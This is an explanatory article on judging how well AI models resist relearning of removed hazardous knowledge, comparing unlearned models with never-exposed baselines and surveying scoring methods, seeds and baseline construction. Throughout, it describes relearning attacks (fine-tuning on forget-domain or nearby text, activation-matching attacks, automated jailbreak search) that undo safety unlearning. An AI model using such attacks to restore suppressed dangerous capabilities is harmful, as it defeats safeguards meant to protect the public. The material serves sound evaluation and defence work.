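# Using a never-exposed baseline model to judge resistance to relearning

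## What relearning is, and the models it can be compared with

An AI model relearns when further training restores knowledge that a developer had removed. Researchers induce relearning deliberately to test how well the removal worked. For example, a company might try to remove the parts of a language model's virology knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A tester then trains the same model on virology papers and measures how soon it answers correctly again. Fast relearning suggests that the removal was shallow. To judge whether relearning is fast, testers have to compare it with the learning speed of another model. They have several models to choose from, and their conclusion can depend on which one they use.

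### Training, filtering and unlearning

A language model is a neural network whose weights, a very long list of numbers, turn a piece of text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of one). Pretraining starts from random weights and runs through an enormous body of text. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of text, computes the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the actual next token. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, narrower set of texts, for instance to turn a raw model into one that answers questions. Accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, is a cruder measure than loss. Guessing on four-choice questions gives an average accuracy of 25%, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about that.

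The forget domain is the knowledge a developer wants a model to lack, and the retain domain is the knowledge the model should keep. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which many later experiments use to measure a model's knowledge of a forget domain. As a proxy for hazardous knowledge, the questions cover knowledge that leads to it or is closely related to it, because a public exam on the hazardous knowledge itself would be dangerous.

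Developers have two broad ways to keep a forget domain out of a model. One is to filter the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked every training document against a list of suspicious biological terms and sent those with two or more matches to a small classifier, which decided whether to drop them. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped all of those documents, 8.42% of the pretraining set. They then trained filtered models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on the remaining documents. A filtered model only approximates one that never saw the forget domain, because any filter misses some documents and removes some harmless ones.

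Unlearning works on the finished model. It is far cheaper, because nobody has to repeat the pretraining, and it is the only option for a developer who discovers the problem late. A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside their questions. As text passes through a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, the activations, on which the next layer works. RMU fine-tunes the model with two aims at once. On forget-domain text, it pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a large random vector, so that the later layers receive something close to noise. On other text, it holds the activations near those of a frozen copy of the original model. Written as a loss to minimise:

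$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert M(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ gives the activations of the model being changed, and $M_0$ gives those of the frozen copy. $x_f$ and $x_r$ are forget-domain and retain-domain texts, $u$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second aim. Only three neighbouring layers change.

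On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell by only one point. But RMU also lowered accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level expected from guessing.

The method may have removed the knowledge or only blocked access to it. Li and colleagues had some evidence of removal. An automated search for prompts that break a model's refusals got the original Yi-34B, a larger model, to answer a dangerous question within 50 search steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But when they fine-tuned a model treated with an early version of the method, using cybersecurity text, its performance came back.

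### Why open weights make relearning matter

Li and colleagues reasonably placed that last result outside their threat model, because a company that keeps its weights on its own servers controls them and can apply unlearning as the last step before it serves the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control. Anyone with enough computing power can download them and keep training the model on any text, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call this the defining challenge of open-weight safety, and report that existing safeguards added after pretraining consistently fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

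Relearning is also possible with some closed models. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface without seeing the weights, and *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) counts these customers among the possible attackers. The company can at least inspect their training data or refuse the job.

### How a relearning test runs

The tester first picks a model and a set of texts to train it on. The texts may come from the forget domain, from harmless public material close to it, or from an unrelated domain, and this choice strongly affects the result. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that resisted relearning when the attacker had only retain-domain data, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had forget-domain data.

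Next the tester sets a training budget and starts training. Published budgets differ by more than an order of magnitude. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained for 500 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The tester periodically measures performance on forget-domain questions or texts held back from the training set. Plotted against the amount of training, these measurements form the relearning curve. Because a single run may use poor settings, Lee and colleagues repeated theirs at several learning rates (which control how much each step changes the weights) and took the highest performance that any run had reached for each number of steps. An attacker would presumably also keep the best run.

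To measure from the curve how difficult relearning was, the tester needs a recovery threshold, the performance at which the knowledge counts as restored. This is often the unmodified model's level. The measure is then the number of tokens or steps, or the amount of compute or money, needed to reach that threshold.

Relearning results can mislead in two ways. First, a model may be able to answer the test questions using shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so they built subsets that resist such shortcuts. Second, unlearning may have damaged the model's general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points on forget-domain questions with a modest relearning budget. Some other unlearned versions regained very little,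 but they looked robust only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A flat relearning curve is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester has also checked the retain domain.

### Three models to compare with

If the curve rises during a relearning test, how to interpret the rise depends on which model the tester uses for comparison.

Comparison with the unmodified model, which was trained on all the data, shows how much capability the developer suppressed. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on biosecurity questions by 32.5 points, so an attack that recovers 30 points has reversed nearly all of the suppression. This comparison may be enough for someone who wants to know how capable the attacked model has become, but it doesn't show where the 30 points came from.

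The model after the attack can be compared with the unlearned model as it stood before the attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports the gain, which is the score after training minus the score before it. Gains can be used to rank unlearning methods. Under the same attack, the best method is the one whose model regains least, provided the model still works. But this ranking is only relative, so the best of ten methods may still have left most of the knowledge in place.

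Both comparisons are limited because any capable model can be taught. A good general model trained on enough virology papers will learn virology, whether or not it has seen the subject before. Recovery alone therefore cannot prove that the knowledge was still in the weights, since the attack may have taught it afresh. Hu and colleagues explicitly distinguish "relearning" from mere "learning", and try to test for the former by choosing training texts that do not contain the answers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an unlearned model on Harry Potter excerpts after removing every sentence that named Hermione Granger, and the model began producing the name again.

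Developers train a never-exposed model as they trained the unmodified model, but without any forget-domain data. Papers call it the oracle, the gold standard or the retrained model. The tester puts it through the same attack as the unlearned model. Any improvement comes from the attacker's texts and the model's general ability, since it had no earlier training on the forget domain.

Suppose an unmodified model answers 64% of the questions and the unlearned one 31%, and 200 steps of training on virology papers bring the unlearned model up to 60%. Compared with the unmodified model, this looks like a failure of unlearning. A never-exposed model trained for the same 200 steps helps explain the result. If it ends at 33%, the papers teach very little in that time, and the unlearned model must have kept something that gave it a large head start. If it ends at 59%, training on the papers can account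 for the unlearned model's score, and the test has produced no evidence that unlearning left anything behind. In both cases the attacker gets a model that scores 60%, so the never-exposed comparison supplements the one with the unmodified model but does not replace it.

"Something that gave it a head start" is deliberately vague. The leftover could be the facts themselves, intact behind a scrambled layer, or something less, such as internal features that happen to make the facts easy to relearn. The comparison detects either but doesn't distinguish between them.

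*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested relearning with Llama 2 and TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, whom no model can know from elsewhere. The researchers unlearned some of the authors with several methods, then fine-tuned on those same authors and plotted the gain from a common zero. With three established methods, the forgotten answers came back rapidly. The paper's own method, DareU, held out longer but still fell short of the retrained model. Comparing DareU only with the other methods would have shown that it did best, but not that it could still improve.

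### Where the retraining standard came from

Relearning attacks had little to do with the origin of this yardstick. It comes from privacy. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, open with an email from the UK Biobank, a store of genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn and that nobody might use their data any longer. Deleting a row from a database is easy. The participants' records had also shaped models that researchers had already trained, and European law on the "right to be forgotten" raised the question of what erasure should mean there. (Whether the law reaches trained models at all is still in dispute.)

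Their answer was that a model after deletion should look as if the record had never been in the training set. Let $A$ be a training algorithm with some randomness in it, $D$ the dataset, $D_{-i}$ the dataset without record $i$, and $R_A$ the deletion procedure. Then $R_A$ counts as deletion if

$$R_A(D, A(D), i) \;=_d\; A(D_{-i})$$

where $=_d$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The definition speaks of distributions because two training runs on identical data already end in different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, adopted much the same test, and added that differing weights do not show that two models saw different data. Retraining from scratch passes trivially, and its cost is the whole reason for seeking anything else. Later work such as *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) relaxed "the same distribution" to "statistically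 almost indistinguishable".

If a deletion procedure produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data, then applying the same further training to both must also produce the same distribution of results, including relearning curves. A gap between the curves that persists over repeated runs is evidence that unlearning did not meet this standard. Matching curves under one attack are weaker evidence that it did, since a different attack might produce different curves. Matching outputs before any attack are weaker evidence still, because Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate a never-exposed one almost perfectly, and it still relearned much faster.

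The standard is harder to apply to a capability than to a record. A developer can say exactly which rows of data make up a participant's medical file, but not exactly which data contain "knowledge useful for a biological attack". In the privacy setting, as Lee and colleagues explain, the forget data and the retain data together make up the whole training set. For capabilities, both are curated samples that only illustrate what should be removed and what should be kept. Someone has to decide where the forget domain ends before training a model without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman but still has to decide what to do with photographs of people in Halloween costumes.

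They also keep the phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks throughout, because retraining removes only what was visibly in the data, and a model may infer the missing content from what remains. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about dangerous capabilities, which a model might rebuild by recombining harmless chemistry or programming knowledge that nobody would think of deleting. This matters little to a privacy officer, because the never-exposed model is right by definition and does everything it can do without the withdrawn record. A safety team, however, cares about what the model can do. If a never-exposed model picks up the forget domain after a few hours of training, an unlearned model that matches it fully meets the deletion standard but offers very little protection.

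## Turning relearning curves into a score

Running the same attack on an unlearned model and a never-exposed model produces two relearning curves. A plot shows which one rises sooner, but ranking a dozen unlearning methods requires a score. Several scores can be computed from the same curves, and they don't always give the same ranking.

### The relearning ratio

Let $P_M(b)$ be the forget-domain performance of a model $M$ after the attacker has spent a budget $b$, and let $\tau$ be the recovery threshold. The relearning cost is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches the threshold:

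$$C_M(\tau) = \min\{\,b : P_M(b) \ge \tau\,\}$$

The relearning ratio divides this cost by that of the never-exposed model $N$:

$$R_M(\tau) = \frac{C_M(\tau)}{C_N(\tau)}$$

If the never-exposed model needs 400 steps and the unlearned model needs 100, the ratio is 0.25, so the unlearned model had a large head start. A ratio of 1 means that earlier exposure to the forget domain saved the attacker no steps, at least with this attack and this threshold. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model needs more steps than a model that never saw the material, which may be a real obstacle for the attacker or may only be a sign of damage.

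The idea is older than computers. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then measured how much effort it took to learn them again. His savings score, from *Memory* (1885), was

$$\text{savings} = \frac{L - R}{L}$$

where $L$ is the effort of the first learning and $R$ that of the relearning. Someone who can no longer recite any of a list may still relearn it faster than a new one, just as a model that scores no better than guessing may still relearn quickly. With the never-exposed model's cost in place of $L$, savings equal one minus the relearning ratio, so a ratio of 0.25 is a saving of 75%. Ebbinghaus could use his own first attempt as the comparison. A tester can't do that, because the unmodified model picked up the forget domain during pretraining, mixed in with everything else. The never-exposed model supplies the missing first attempt.

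Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, defined such a ratio for image classifiers and named it the Anamnesis Index:

$$\mathrm{AIN} = \frac{r_t(M_u, M_{orig}, \alpha)}{r_t(M_s, M_{orig}, \alpha)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of training steps a model needs to come within $\alpha$% of the unmodified model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. $M_u$ is the unlearned model, $M_{orig}$ the unmodified one, and $M_s$ a model trained from scratch on the remaining classes. The index is therefore a relearning ratio whose threshold is slightly below the unmodified model's accuracy. The margin is there because some unlearned models regained much of their accuracy within very few steps but then stayed short of the original figure for a long time, and a strict threshold would have made them look resistant. Chundawat and colleagues suggest a margin of 5 to 10%, because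 a much wider one pushes every score towards 1 and a much narrower one makes the scores unstable.

They consider a value of 1 ideal. A value far below 1 means that information about the forgotten classes remains, perhaps because unlearning changed little beyond the last layers. They also count a value far above 1 as a fault, since the weights may have moved so far that an observer could detect the unlearning. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their main method scored 0.81 and their baseline method scored 0.11.

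With two other network designs, however, the main method scored 211 and 212 on the same photographs. Chundawat and colleagues call such values anomalous and explain that the retrained model had reached the target within a single pass through the data, which left a tiny number to divide by. On handwritten digits, the baseline method failed to remove anything from one network, which still recognised the digit it was meant to forget 99.37% of the time (99.59% before). Its index was 1, the ideal score, although by the formula its relearning time should have been zero. Probably both models had passed the threshold by the first check and so received the same count. A tester can guard against both problems by checking the curves more often near the start and confirming that the unlearned model is below the threshold before the attack begins.

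### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

The ratio depends on the threshold. In the following invented example, a tester compares two unlearning methods at two thresholds.

| Model | Steps to reach 40% | Ratio at 40% | Steps to reach 60% | Ratio at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 200 | 1.33 | 250 | 0.63 |
| Method B | 50 | 0.33 | 350 | 0.88 |
| Never-exposed model | 150 | 1.00 | 400 | 1.00 |

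At 40%, method A looks better than the never-exposed model, and method B looks like a failure. At 60%, method B is nearly as good as the never-exposed model, and method A is clearly worse. Both pairs of ratios are correct, and the rankings differ because the curves cross.

The stretch between the thresholds, from 40% to 60%, helps explain the reversal. Method A's model covers it in 50 steps, while the never-exposed model takes 250. Method A's model relearns slowly at first and then much faster than a model learning the subject for the first time, as one would expect if unlearning had blocked access to knowledge that was still there. Method B's model gains its first points quickly but then takes 300 steps to cover the same stretch, slightly more than the never-exposed model. It may have kept something superficial, such as the field's vocabulary, and lost the rest.

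Comparing the two methods with the unmodified model would hide all of this. The unmodified model already scores above 60%, so it needs no steps to reach either threshold, and both methods would look resistant next to it. A ratio couldn't be computed either, because it would mean dividing by zero.

A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the curves can make either method score better. It is safer to fix the threshold in advance, at a level of performance that matters for the purpose of the test, and to publish the ratio at several other levels too.

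### Performance after a fixed budget

Many experiments fix the attacker's budget and compare the performance that each model reaches. This gives a score even when a relearning curve never reaches a chosen threshold, but interpreting the score still requires a never-exposed model for comparison. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes classifiers retrained without one class, for ten different classes. They scored 0% on the missing class before a relearning attack and between 39% and 86% after it. Under the same attack, one classifier that had learned a class and then unlearned it through fine-tuning rose from 0% to 33% on that class, while the classifier that had never seen it rose to 80%. Without the never-exposed classifier, the rise to 33% would look like a partial failure of unlearning.

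In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made a similar comparison with image generators. They compared how much an unlearned model changed over 50 attack updates with the change in a model retrained on the retain data alone. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model regained the lost class more slowly than the retrained one. On photographs of celebrities, it regained the lost material faster, so they concluded that it still encoded the forgotten data.

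Lee and colleagues put the never-exposed model into the score itself. To measure how much robustness their method, UNDO, adds to ordinary unlearning, they used the fraction

$$\frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where each $P$ is forget-domain performance under attack. Their "filtered" model counts as never-exposed, because they built its training data without the forget domain. Suppose that after the attack the ordinary unlearned model scores 60%, the never-exposed model 35%, and the new method's model 40%. The fraction is $(40-60)/(35-60) = 0.8$, so the method has closed four fifths of the gap. Zero means no improvement on ordinary unlearning, 1 means the robustness of the never-exposed model, and a value above 1 is possible. The formula works equally well with accuracy, where a high value is good for the attacker, and with loss,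 where a low value is, because the signs cancel.

The fraction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. This happens if the ordinary unlearned model is already robust, and it can happen after a very long attack, when every model has learned the subject and the curves have converged. The choice of budget, like the choice of threshold, can also reverse a ranking. In the invented example, if the curves only rise, method B's model is more capable after 100 steps, but method A's is more capable after 300.

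### Adding up the whole curve

A score can also use every point on the curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, sum the excess error during relearning:

$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi_t - \Phi^{*}\right]$$

$\Phi_t$ is the model's error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\Phi^{*}$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. A model whose error stays high for longer gets a larger sum. No threshold is necessary, and $K$ only has to be large enough for the curve to flatten.

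Their analysis also reveals a weakness of the measure. For gradient descent on a convex loss (a bowl-shaped one, which real neural networks don't have), they prove that

$$\mathrm{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\left(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^{*}\right)$$

The fraction compares how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction, $\lambda_1$, and its flattest, $\lambda_d$. When the two are very different, training has to take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it moves slowly along the flat one. This factor represents how difficult relearning is. The bracket is the model's loss on the forget set before the attack, $\mathcal{L}_0$, minus the lowest loss it can reach, $\mathcal{L}^{*}$. An unlearning method can therefore raise the limit on its score either by making relearning difficult or merely by giving the model a high loss before the attack. Tran and Woo designed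 their unlearning method to make the delay as long as possible. Under the retraining standard, the target would be the never-exposed model's delay.

### When the models start from different scores

Comparing how far each model's score rises is the simplest way to allow for different starting points, but it can mislead because a model whose score rises less can still end up more capable. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on 80% of the forget set, and the tester measures accuracy on the other 20%. On cybersecurity questions, a version of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with RMU and two add-ons rose from 31.7% to 43.3%, while a version unlearned with MLP Breaking and one add-on rose from 20.2% to 37.2%. The RMU version looks more robust because it rose by 11.6 points rather than 17.0, but it leaves the attacker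 with a model that scores about six points higher.

Part of the 17-point rise may not reflect knowledge. Accuracy here is the probability that a model assigns to the right one of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. A model at 20.2% is below that level and tends to avoid right answers. An attack that only removed this tendency would add almost five points without teaching the model anything.

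Xiao and colleagues accept that the rise in accuracy is hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies, so they used a matched comparison to test whether their own add-on, MCU, improved MLP Breaking with the add-on CIR. CIR keeps the unlearning updates away from directions that many texts share, which relearning would easily restore, and MCU applies a similar idea to the loss. They saved a copy of each model after every epoch (one pass through the data) of unlearning, attacked every copy, and compared copies with almost the same accuracy before the attack. On the cybersecurity questions, the attack raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it. On the biosecurity questions, it raised accuracy from 23.2% to 29.6% without MCU and from 22.8% to 25.4% with it.

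MCU did help, but matching the starting points reduced its apparent effect on the rise in accuracy. In the cybersecurity results, the difference between the two rises fell from 11.3 points before matching to 6.6 after, so the starting points had accounted for about 40% of the apparent advantage. The difference between the final accuracies hardly changed (5.6 points before matching, 6.3 after).

The comparison doesn't include a never-exposed model, so it only ranks the two versions. A tester who has such a model could use the same procedure and pick the unlearned copy whose starting score is closest to that model's.

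When testers can't match the models' starting points, they can correct for the difference by calculation, but different corrections can give opposite answers. In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) worked with language models that sort bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. They removed four kinds through unlearning and compared the result with an "oracle" fine-tuned without examples of those four. (The oracle is never-exposed only with respect to fine-tuning, because the base model's pretraining and the names of the options still help it recognise many of the requests.) They then retrained both models on a few examples of each missing kind and measured the average probability of the right answer on unseen messages after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 25 updates.

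From each curve, Wu and Lim calculated the area $A$, which is the average probability over the whole attack. With $p_0$ for the probability at the start, they compared the unlearned model and the oracle in three ways:

- the difference in $A$, with no correction;
- the difference in $A - p_0$, the average gain;
- the difference in $(A - p_0)/(1 - p_0)$, the gain as a share of what the model still had to gain.

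In one run with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, whether the unlearned model relearned faster than the oracle depends on the formula. The unlearned model started at 0.614 and the oracle at 0.477, and the areas under their relearning curves were 0.896 and 0.790. Without correcting for the starting scores, the unlearned model is ahead by 0.106. Its average gain is smaller, at 0.282 against 0.313. But it had only 0.386 left to gain, while the oracle had 0.523, so as a share of the possible gain it is ahead by 0.132. For Apertus-8B, another open model, the unlearned version started below its oracle and came out ahead on all three measures in every run, which is much stronger evidence of a head start.

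### When a curve never reaches the threshold

One of the curves may still be below the threshold when the attack ends. The tester then knows only that relearning takes more training than the budget allowed. Statisticians call such a measurement right-censored.

Wu and Lim list the first check at which each unlearned model and its oracle reached a probability of 0.5 and of 0.8. In one run with the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, the unlearned model had reached 0.8 by update 5, but the oracle had not reached it when the attack ended at update 25. They record the oracle's value as "not reached" and don't estimate when it would have reached 0.8. The relearning ratio must then be below $5/25 = 0.2$. Entering 25 for the oracle would give a ratio of exactly 0.2 and understate the unlearned model's head start. Leaving the run out would be worse, because it is one of the clearest signs of leftover knowledge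 in the experiment.

If the never-exposed model reaches the threshold after 100 steps and the unlearned model has not reached it after 1,000, the ratio of the unlearned model's steps to the never-exposed model's is above 10. If neither model reaches the threshold, the ratio at that threshold is unknown, and the tester needs a longer attack or a lower threshold. When some step counts are only lower limits, the tester can't calculate a mean over several runs but can often still calculate a median. For example, if two of five equally long runs never reach the threshold, the median is the step count of the slowest run that did.

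Widely spaced checks create a milder form of the same problem. In a second run with the same small model, the unlearned version reached 0.8 at the check after update 10 and the oracle at the check after update 25, for an apparent ratio of 0.4. But the unlearned version could have crossed 0.8 anywhere between updates 5 and 10, and the oracle anywhere between updates 10 and 25, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The individual ratios are therefore very rough, but the direction is clear. Over all 18 runs, the unlearned model reached 0.8 at an earlier check than its oracle in 14 and at the same check in four.

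The unlearned Qwen3.5-9B started above the lower threshold of 0.5, so it needed no updates to reach it. Its ratio at that threshold is zero regardless of how fast it learns.

### Repeated runs and the strongest attack

Those 18 runs came from only three unlearned models and their three oracles. Wu and Lim varied the number of examples and the attack's random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. For the small Qwen model with one example per kind of request, the unlearned version's advantage in average gain was 0.087 with one attack seed and 0.022 with the other.

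Repeating the attack does not capture chance variation in how the models were made. When Wu and Lim repeated the original training and unlearning of Apertus-8B with a different seed, unlearning closed 0.17 of the gap to the oracle's behaviour instead of 0.55, even before any attack. A convincing ratio therefore needs several unlearned models and several never-exposed ones, which are more expensive to produce. Lee and colleagues used five seeds and reported the median with error bars. The never-exposed models will differ by chance in how much training they need to learn the material, and an unlearned model that falls within that spread has not shown a head start.

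The attack's settings matter as much as the seeds. A learning rate that suits the unlearned model may be too low for the never-exposed one, or so high that its training becomes unstable. If both models must use the same learning rate, the ratio partly measures how well that rate suits each of them. The remedy is to keep each model's strongest run, as Lee and colleagues did. The ratio is then the least training the unlearned model needed divided by the least the never-exposed model needed, even if those two runs used different settings. The attack still counts as the same for both models if it uses the same texts and tries the same list of settings.

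No single attack is the strongest against every model. Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that trains an unlearned model's internal activations to resemble the original model's, and they expected it to be stronger than ordinary fine-tuning. On the cybersecurity questions, it brought a model unlearned with a simple method to 58.6%, compared with 57.0% for fine-tuning, but it brought their most robust model to only 28.7%, compared with 31.6%. On the biosecurity questions, fine-tuning was the stronger attack against the simple method and the weaker one against the robust model. A tester who used only one of the two attacks would have overestimated the robustness of some of these models.

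The best result from many attempts is also partly luck, and more so as the number of attempts grows. The tester should therefore give every model the same number of attempts, then repeat the best setting with new seeds and use only the new runs to calculate the ratio.

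## How a never-exposed model is built, and how clean it has to be

Every relearning ratio divides by the amount of training the never-exposed model needs to learn the forget domain, so a mistake in building that model affects every score. If forget-domain text remains in its training data, it learns the domain too quickly, the denominator shrinks, and unlearned models look more resistant than they are. If the developer removes too much, the model also lacks neighbouring knowledge that the unmodified model had. It then learns the domain too slowly, and unlearned models look less resistant than they are.

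### Exact retraining

The most direct method is to repeat the original training without the forget-domain text, but this is impractical for a large model. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, the main pretraining run of the 70-billion-weight version used about 6 million GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens. Few developers would use that much compute to train a model that serves only as a comparison, let alone several.

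Researchers therefore retrain small models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights. In each pair, the "standard" model was trained on ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" model was trained on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions spliced in. They inserted each item between two existing documents and trimmed the sequence back to its usual length, so both models trained on almost the same text in the same order. Training one 8-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 GPU-hours, and the whole suite took about 200,000.

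Adding text to a clean corpus is easier than finding and removing everything that belongs to a forget domain. Wei and colleagues knew exactly what they had inserted and how often. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the insertions, so that the standard model would not be trained on the same text from another source. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus, and the models trained with and without them showed no difference in general ability.

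Even so, the standard model is not quite the right baseline for the unlearning test that Wei and colleagues ran. They used RMU and two other methods to remove half of the most often repeated items while keeping the other half. The standard model had seen neither half, but a true never-exposed model would have seen the half to be kept. Wei and colleagues therefore took the standard model's scores on the items to forget and the perturbed model's scores on everything else as their target. No method reached it. This target is good enough for comparing scores, but a tester can't run a relearning attack on it because it isn't an actual model.

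### Invented facts

Researchers can avoid pretraining altogether if they invent the forget domain. For the TOFU benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on all 200 authors to produce the unmodified model, and another copy on only 198, 190 or 180 of them to produce the never-exposed model, which they call the retain model. They ran all their experiments on two workstation GPUs.

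Inventing facts that a model couldn't guess took some care. When first given a generic prompt, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in most of their book titles. Maini and colleagues then specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

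Some of the answers are still predictable. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured the loss of a retain model that had never seen 20 of the authors. Its loss was roughly 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about those authors, compared with about 8 on new questions that no model in the experiment had learned. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and lowering the loss by one nat makes the right text about 2.7 times as probable.) Yang and Yeung suggest that the model learns the style of the answers from the other 180 authors, which makes the missing answers easier to infer. The retain model is still a valid baseline, but it has less left to learn, so an attack on it measures only part of the effort needed to learn such facts from nothing.

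TOFU also differs from the case that worries safety teams, because its facts enter the model in a short fine-tuning run at the end of training, while knowledge of virology builds up throughout pretraining, mixed with everything else. Wei and colleagues built their suite partly because of this limitation.

Yang and Yeung's test bed is a compromise between the two. They continued the pretraining of small open models, with up to 1.7 billion weights, on a stream of text that contained two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. To build the baseline, they replayed the same stream without the facts to forget. Without the facts to keep, a developer could "unlearn" the facts to forget perfectly by restoring the backup from before the stream. Restoring it now also removes the facts to keep, and the loss on those facts is then 6.6, against 2.4 for the baseline.

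### Filtered pretraining

For a real capability, the developer has to filter the corpus and pretrain a model from scratch on what is left. Filters can be very imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that at the setting where the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Even a developer who knows exactly which passages to delete may fail to keep a new model from learning them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, pretrained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens. They collected the 50-token passages that each model could finish word for word when given the first half, about 150,000 of them for the 1.6-billion-weight model. Then they deleted every exact copy from the corpus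 and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could still finish about 1% of the passages.

They found two reasons. The filter had missed near-copies of some passages, such as versions with small changes in wording. Other passages followed a pattern that a model can continue without having seen it, such as counting in Roman numerals. Only the near-copies make a baseline unclean, because a model trained on perfectly filtered data should still be able to count in Roman numerals. A surprisingly good score on the forget domain is therefore a reason to search the training data again, but it doesn't prove that the filter failed.

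### What the baseline has to match

The never-exposed model needs the same architecture, tokenizer and training settings as the unmodified model, and these are easy to copy. The amount of training is harder to match, because removing text leaves less to train on. The developer can either train for fewer steps or replace the removed text with other text.

TOFU's retain model gets less fine-tuning than the unmodified model. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes the usual recipe, which fine-tunes both models with the same configuration, including five passes over the data. With Maini and colleagues' batches of 32, that takes 625 steps for the unmodified model's 4,000 question-answer pairs, but only about 563 for the retain model's 3,600 pairs, which cover 180 authors. The retain model therefore gets a tenth less training on this kind of question.

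Shilov and colleagues filled the gap instead. They removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained the filtered models for the same number of steps as the unmodified one, so other articles took the place of the biology. This gave the filtered models extra practice on everything else. To measure its effect, Shilov and colleagues trained unfiltered models of four sizes and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach a given loss. On general subjects such as history and geography, a model without the biology articles did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10% more compute. A model from a stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, did as well as one trained with 15% more. (The conversion is probably rough, since biology was only 3.7% of the text.)

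In the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, filtering instead reduced performance. The first model performed like an unfiltered model trained with 7% less compute, and the strictly filtered model like one trained with 67% less. The strictly filtered model is thus slightly better at history than the unmodified model but much worse at chemistry, so an attacker who teaches it biology may have to teach it some chemistry first.

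No baseline can match both the total and retain-domain token counts, unless the forget domain is so small that the difference doesn't matter, as in *Hubble*. For a relearning test, ability on neighbouring subjects is probably the most important thing to match, because a model builds on it when learning the forget domain. The tester can at least measure this ability before the attack and report any difference.

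The baseline can also be used to check the tests themselves. Yang and Yeung first judged unlearned models by fixed limits, such as a maximum loss on the facts a model should keep. The baseline passed all of these tests in only one of 45 combinations of model and random seed. Even the unmodified model, which had learned those facts, exceeded the loss limit on them in 41. Almost no unlearned model had met the limits either, because the limits were too strict.

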